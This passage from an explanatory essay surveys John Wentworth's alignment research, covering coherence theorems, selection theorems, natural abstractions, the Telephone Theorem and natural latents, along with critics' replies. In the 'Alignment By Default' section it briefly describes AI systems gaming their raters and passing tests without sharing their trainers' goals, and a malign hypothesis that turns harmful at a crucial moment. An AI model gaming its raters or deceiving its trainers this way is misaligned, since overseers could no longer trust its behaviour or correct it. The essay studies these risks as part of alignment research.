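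Petersen answered that Thornley's full proposal has further conditions to prevent this, though he had not yet worked out formally how they combine with his rule. He did show that some gaps must remain. However many unforeseen choices come up, the agent can pick freely between at least as many options as there are groups of options it can't compare. For the pizzas, that means at least two options, such as the best pepperoni and the best mushroom.

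Petersen seems right that an agent can avoid waste without having complete preferences. But that doesn't mean the gaps in its preferences would persist in its behaviour, which is what matters for a shutdown button. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had said that his objection would be answered by an agent whose choices continue to show the gaps without anyone having to limit its abilities or simplify its surroundings.

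Wentworth has since put less weight on the theorems themselves. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) deals with a very simple world in which each action fully determines what happens next. In the comments, he wrote that he uses utility maximization mainly because it makes various problems easy to illustrate, and that the problems usually remain without it. He also argued that anything that can make and carry out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximizes a utility function over distant parts of the world. One reader objected that a system can have preferences about a resource and plan ahead without trying to get as much of it as possible.

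*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (May 2026) raises a different objection, which applies even if the argument for completeness is right. A utility function can cover an agent's whole history, including its own actions, not just the state of the world. An AI that manages investments could care about how it makes a profit as well as how much, and in theory it could compete with one that cares only about profit. If so, proving that a capable AI has a utility function would tell us fairly little about whether it is dangerous. That would depend more on what goes into the function, which Wentworth, in his self-review, had called the harder half of the type signature.

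### Selection theorems

Wentworth had turned the question about goals into a research programme in *Selection Theorems*, posted in September 2021. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favour across a broad range of environments. Coherence theorems are an example if the process selects against waste, and a theorem that predicts modular structure would be another. Wentworth wanted such theorems to describe an agent's internal structure: how it represents its goals and its model of the world, what the inputs and outputs of each are, and how both are embedded in a physical system.

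The reader who hoped to work on the subject reviewed it at length in the 2021 Review and was enthusiastic about the programme. The reviewer compared the programme to a famous result in computer science. Any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*, whatever computer it runs on. The reviewer hoped for equally general guarantees about the safety of AI systems, which would still hold if developers changed how they build them. They also liked that newcomers could start contributing fairly quickly.

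The same reviewer doubted that "agent" was the right category. A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't look much like an agent, and theorems about agents might not apply to it. The reviewer proposed studying optimization processes and what they produce. They also objected that coherence theorems assume preferences are complete and don't depend on the past, an assumption that fits neither people nor markets.

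Another researcher, who analysed the programme in detail, pointed out that the existing theorems constrain only behaviour. A proof that a system must act like a committee doesn't show that it contains one. Readers had raised the same worry about the 2019 post. Wentworth welcomed the analysis because it listed ways to test a selection theorem by experiment. A third researcher found it plausible that the programme would improve our understanding of how AI systems behave, but was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI.

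Wentworth did not review *Selection Theorems* himself. The long review, from January 2023, made a complaint about complete preferences that he had helped to popularise. Five months later, he and Lorell published their argument that capable systems would tend to complete their preferences.

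## Whether AI systems will learn human values as a natural concept

People mostly care about things like trees, friends and homes, and rarely about atoms. Wentworth therefore asked in *The Pointers Problem* how to refer, within an AI's model of the world, to the things people value. His 2020 post *Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary machine learning might solve this problem without anyone intending it to.

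### How it could happen by default

The argument starts with a system that learns only to predict, such as a network that fills in missing words or parts of pictures. If it predicts the human world well, human values must be in its model somewhere, because they affect what people do. That isn't much use unless someone can find them, which Wentworth thought was the hard part. A simulation of every molecule in a woman's body would also predict her behaviour, but nobody could look at it and find her values.

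A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains the trees but has no label marking where they are. Yet some networks trained on prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction. Real networks lack the capacity to track every molecule, so they learn the summary instead.

He thought human values might turn up in the same way. He saw "human" as about as natural an abstraction as "tree", and he expected people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. A tree is a natural abstraction despite being a jumble inside, so human values could be one too, even if they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values.

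Developers would next train the system to act on that representation, using data that is always an imperfect proxy for what people want. Suppose people rate a household robot's work from photographs of the kitchen. After a few hundred ratings, "the kitchen is clean" and "the kitchen looks clean in photographs" may fit the ratings equally well. If the robot already has a simple concept of what its owners want, relying on that concept may be the easiest way to get good ratings. After many more ratings, however, it could learn that a mess in the cupboards never lowers its score.

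The data therefore has to be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how the rating process works. Wentworth admitted that this range of quality may not exist, and he expected most training objectives to miss it. Developers might still find a training objective that works through trial and error. The main danger he saw was that they would select systems that only appear to do what people want.

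He gave this second step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming that the system does represent human values simply. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his estimate of about 10% for the whole path in the short term. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term, since people would have to trust the first aligned AI to design its successors without any sure way of checking that it was aligned.

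Several readers questioned the second step. One pointed out that a system that predicts people well will also have concepts for what various groups *say* about values. Ratings come from what people say, so those concepts should fit the ratings better than the values themselves do. This looks like the most serious difficulty, because more data makes it worse. Another argued that a system can understand what its trainers want without sharing their goals, and could use that understanding to pass their tests.

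### What Wentworth told the reviewers

Wentworth did not write a self-review of *Alignment By Default*, so his later opinion of it has to come from his replies to other people. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post at length for the 2020 Review, in the winter of 2021–22.

Byrnes mostly accepted the idea of natural abstractions. Brains and image-recognition networks both have a concept of a tree, and neither has one for "head or thumb but not any other body part". But he thought which concepts are natural depended on the learner as well as the world. Both kinds of learner are built to look for patterns that recur, occupy one region of space and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. He also saw naturalness as a matter of degree, since people can form the head-or-thumb concept if they try.

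Byrnes was less convinced about human values, which he thought could mean either the values an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection or whatever people mean by the phrase in everyday speech. He said he wouldn't recognise the philosopher's values even after seeing ten examples. A system can learn the everyday notion from text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but Byrnes considered that notion a contradictory mess. He expected an AI that maximized it to produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world. He thought a 10% chance of this path working was much too high, and that if something like it did work, it would be because people had solved the remaining problems along the way.

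In his reply, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He was "much less confident" that human values themselves are, for the reasons Byrnes had given. He told Kosoy that almost everyone he had discussed the post with had missed this distinction. Their confusion is understandable, because the post moves from trees to humans to human values and gives its 70% estimate for the values.

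The weaker claim may still be enough for some of the argument. Kosoy recast the post as a claim about how much data a system needs. Suppose a system has already learned 1,000 concepts, and some preference depends on three of them. Picking out the three takes about 30 bits, or 30 yes-or-no answers if each one halves the remaining possibilities. Describing the same preference in terms of raw pixels could take vastly more. On this account, values only need a short description in terms of natural concepts, even if they aren't a natural concept themselves. Wentworth agreed that this was what he needed.

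Kosoy called the post insightful and important but somewhat too optimistic. One of her worries was that a learning system might come to rely on a malign hypothesis, one that predicts well for a while and then gives a harmful answer at a crucial moment. Wentworth answered that such a hypothesis loses influence whenever it departs from its best predictions, and will end up with none unless something in the outside world helps it. Kosoy replied that this was no consolation, because the hypothesis could use its limited influence to cause a single irreversible catastrophe. Her objection seems right, since a guarantee about the long run doesn't help much if a catastrophe happens first.

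Kosoy also thought Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in rival methods than in his own. He had written that an AI which infers a utility function from people's behaviour can at best approximate their values, whereas alignment by default would give it a basically correct model of them. Wentworth explained that he was comparing the best case for each method. Kosoy objected that inferring values from behaviour doesn't require assuming a utility function, and he agreed that he had meant only the versions that do.

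### From 70% to 85%

In a later comment on another writer's survey of the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth said he would now raise the 70% to "at least 85%". He described this as the probability that both the hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions. The estimate did not cover human values themselves, about which he remained more uncertain.

The number in the post was for a simple representation of human *values*, so the 85% isn't quite an update of it. The 85% also doesn't raise the 10% for the whole path. If the 85% covers only the inputs, it must still be multiplied by the chance that values are simple to describe in terms of those inputs, and Wentworth gave no number for that.

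His main reason for doubt was that values differ a lot between cultures, while people everywhere agree fairly well about what counts as a tree. The other writer suggested that even these disagreements mildly support the hypothesis, since two people can argue about how much liberty matters only if they both have the concept of liberty. Wentworth had a similar view of unfamiliar concepts. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they arrived somewhere snowy.

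### The 2021 project

Wentworth considered the natural abstraction hypothesis an empirical claim, and in spring 2021 he began a six-month project, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, to build tools for testing it. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called its two familiar claims abstractability (the world allows small summaries) and convergence (different minds learn roughly the same summaries). He added a third claim, human-compatibility (these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language).

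To test abstractability and human-compatibility, Wentworth planned to simulate something realistic in detail, calculate which information reaches distant parts of the simulation, and check whether the amount was small and whether people would recognise the information. To test convergence, he planned to train various systems in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the trained systems. He eventually wanted to build a thermometer for abstractions, a program that could examine any environment and list the concepts in it. He could then use it on the real world and check whether it listed trees and cars.

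An early test used networks of randomly connected variables with linear relationships. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on how they are counted. This supports abstractability in a toy case, but the test can't assess human-compatibility because people have no everyday concepts for pieces of a random network.

One reader doubted that there was a single natural set of concepts, and gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators. They keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars, and they and Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding each other's methods. Wentworth replied that needs and values affect which abstractions people use, but not which ones are available. He expected the available ones to be distinct, with no other concept almost the same as "tree". If so,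 a few examples would be enough to identify the one somebody meant. Even so, the navigators are some evidence that more abstractions are available than one might expect.

In September 2021, Wentworth reported on his progress in a second *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* post. He had hoped to extend the linear method to more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but the plan failed almost immediately because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they wipe out most information about the past. Which information survives depends on how the whole system behaves, so it can't be determined by looking at one small region. He went back to theory and derived a result he called the Telephone Theorem.

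### What survives a long chain

The theorem takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the later versions M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on:

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …

Each version depends only on the one before it, so information about M₀ can be lost but never regained. The amount can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off.

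Suppose the message consists of two yes-or-no answers. Every player passes on the first correctly, so it survives however many players there are, but each has a 10% chance of reversing the second. After *n* players, the second answer is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ. That is 90% after one player, about 55% after ten and less than 51% after twenty, which is barely better than a coin toss.

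The theorem generalises this. In the limit of a very long chain, the only information that survives is information carried by a quantity that stays exactly the same from one message to the next:

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

Here f and g are rules for calculating the quantity from each message. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. The proof uses the fact that if two successive messages contain the same information about M₀, anyone who sees either one should assign the same probabilities to the possible values of M₀. Those probabilities are then a quantity that can be calculated from either message.

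The same reasoning applies to physical objects. Heat from a toaster passes through one layer of air after another before it reaches a distant thermometer, and each layer is like a player in the game. For a sealed box of gas, the layers can be moments in time. Collisions soon scramble the details of where each molecule was, but the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

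A reader pointed out that people often recover lost information, for example by asking a friend to repeat something a week later. The theorem can account for this if each layer includes every route by which information could travel, including the friend's memory, but this makes the layers much harder to identify in practice.

The constraint also only has to hold exactly in the limit. Someone could cut two pieces of string to match the length of a third, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No single piece preserves the original length. But the average length of all the pieces changes less with each round, because more errors cancel out, so it still carries some information about the first string.

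Wentworth was excited because conserved quantities are much easier to look for than full probability distributions, which are impractical to compute when there are many variables. He thought he was "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and output its natural abstractions.

### What the theorem did not establish

Reviewers disagreed about the theorem in the 2021 Review, held in the winter of 2022–23. One said it had stuck in their head all year. Another, who reviewed the project's two main posts, found the plan worthwhile but asked what would count as success or failure.

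Leon Lang wrote what he called an "uncharitable summary" of the theorem, which reduced it to two claims. The first is that to predict M₀ from a later message, one needs only the probabilities the message implies for M₀. The second is that these probabilities eventually settle down, because information can't go on being lost forever. Lang considered the first claim a tautology, though he found the mathematics interesting. Wentworth really wanted to replace the probabilities with something like temperature or volume, and Lang had no idea how one would find such quantities in general. He also noticed that the theorem concerns what a chain preserves about one fixed thing, M₀, whereas a useful abstraction of a tree should help to predict many different things far away from it.

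In March 2023, Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan published *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique that also formally proved several of Wentworth's results. They objected that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, whereas real abstractions work over finite distances, and that the results didn't explain how a mind would represent an abstraction. Wentworth agreed with both points. They also thought some key claims lacked theoretical support. In response, Wentworth made his most important concession, that he had been treating deterministic constraints as if they implied small summaries because they usually do in physics. He wrote that in hindsight this implication was "arguably not true in general at all".

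If every player in the game passes on a perfect copy of a million-pixel photograph, the whole photograph is conserved, so the theorem holds even though the amount of information hasn't shrunk. The theorem describes what kind of information can travel a long way, but doesn't show that there is only a little of it. The concession matters because the hypothesis depends on summaries being small.

Wentworth rejected another objection, that his definitions depend on which variables one uses to describe a system. He argued that physical influences are local, which makes some ways of dividing up the world much more sensible than others. One critic replied that physicists reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, a description that isn't local.

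The critics also worried that the project had produced no major experiments after almost two years. Wentworth said he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He explained that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, and that adding rigour too early could mean formalizing the wrong thing. This is a reasonable way to do early research, but it left the project without the test it was supposed to deliver. Much of the evidence that different networks learn similar features has come from other people using other methods.

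Nate Soares was harsher. Wentworth had told him that the mathematics was "merely suggestive at this point", but Soares felt that Wentworth still oversold it and didn't understand its limitations. Soares complained that the Telephone Theorem applies only to infinite chains, and that its result isn't the limit of any sensible result about finite ones. In the example above, a listener after three players would still get the second answer right about 76% of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover that remaining information. He also thought that another of the project's main results, about the mathematical form that the probabilities of distant parts of the world should take, followed rather trivially from an assumption that was too strong.

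Wentworth accepted part of this in his exchange with the other critics. When one of them said that most of the work on finite systems still lay ahead, he replied that the work had indeed proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts. Two months after the critique, in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he proposed a different result as a better foundation for the theory.

### Natural latents

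Wentworth and David Lorell's more recent work centres on natural latents. A latent is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. It is natural if it meets two conditions. First, once someone knows the latent, learning one observation doesn't help them predict the others. Second, they can work out the latent from any one part of the observations alone.

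A biased coin approximately meets both conditions after 1,000 tosses. Once someone knows its bias, the first 500 tosses don't help them predict the last 500. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias fairly well.

The definition is useful because it makes translation possible. Suppose Ana and Ben make the same predictions about the coin, but Ana's latent is the chance of heads and Ben's is the odds. Given Ana's latent, the two halves of the tosses are independent, but each half alone is enough to determine Ben's latent. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Ana's latent must determine Ben's. By the same argument, Ben's latent must determine Ana's. For example, a 75% chance of heads is the same as odds of three to one.

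This argument doesn't need the infinite chain that the Telephone Theorem does, but it needs a version that tolerates small errors, since 500 tosses never reveal a coin's bias exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) covers the case where the observations nearly determine the latent's value. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell presented the theory in the paper *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. An ontology is the set of concepts that a mind uses to divide up the world.

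Natural latents give Wentworth a better answer to the question of translation than he had in 2021. If an AI and a person each have a natural latent for the same observations, they can translate between the two latents. But the theory doesn't guarantee that such a latent exists for any particular human concept. A reader of the 2021 project suspected that "justice" would be harder than "tree", because people's idea of justice depends on social instincts that evolution happened to give them. The same worry applies to human values as a whole.

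An online overview of alignment research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on *Natural abstractions*. It also lists related theories by other researchers, including Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, another mathematical account of concepts.

In May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a less ambitious alternative, that minds arrive at the same concepts when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs similarly developed the same general shape from very different ancestors because they faced similar demands. The overlap between minds can be real and useful but still disappear when developers change a system's design or training. If so, finding a good concept of human values in a predictive model would be less reassuring than Wentworth hoped in 2020, because his path to alignment requires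 the concept to survive further training under a different kind of pressure.
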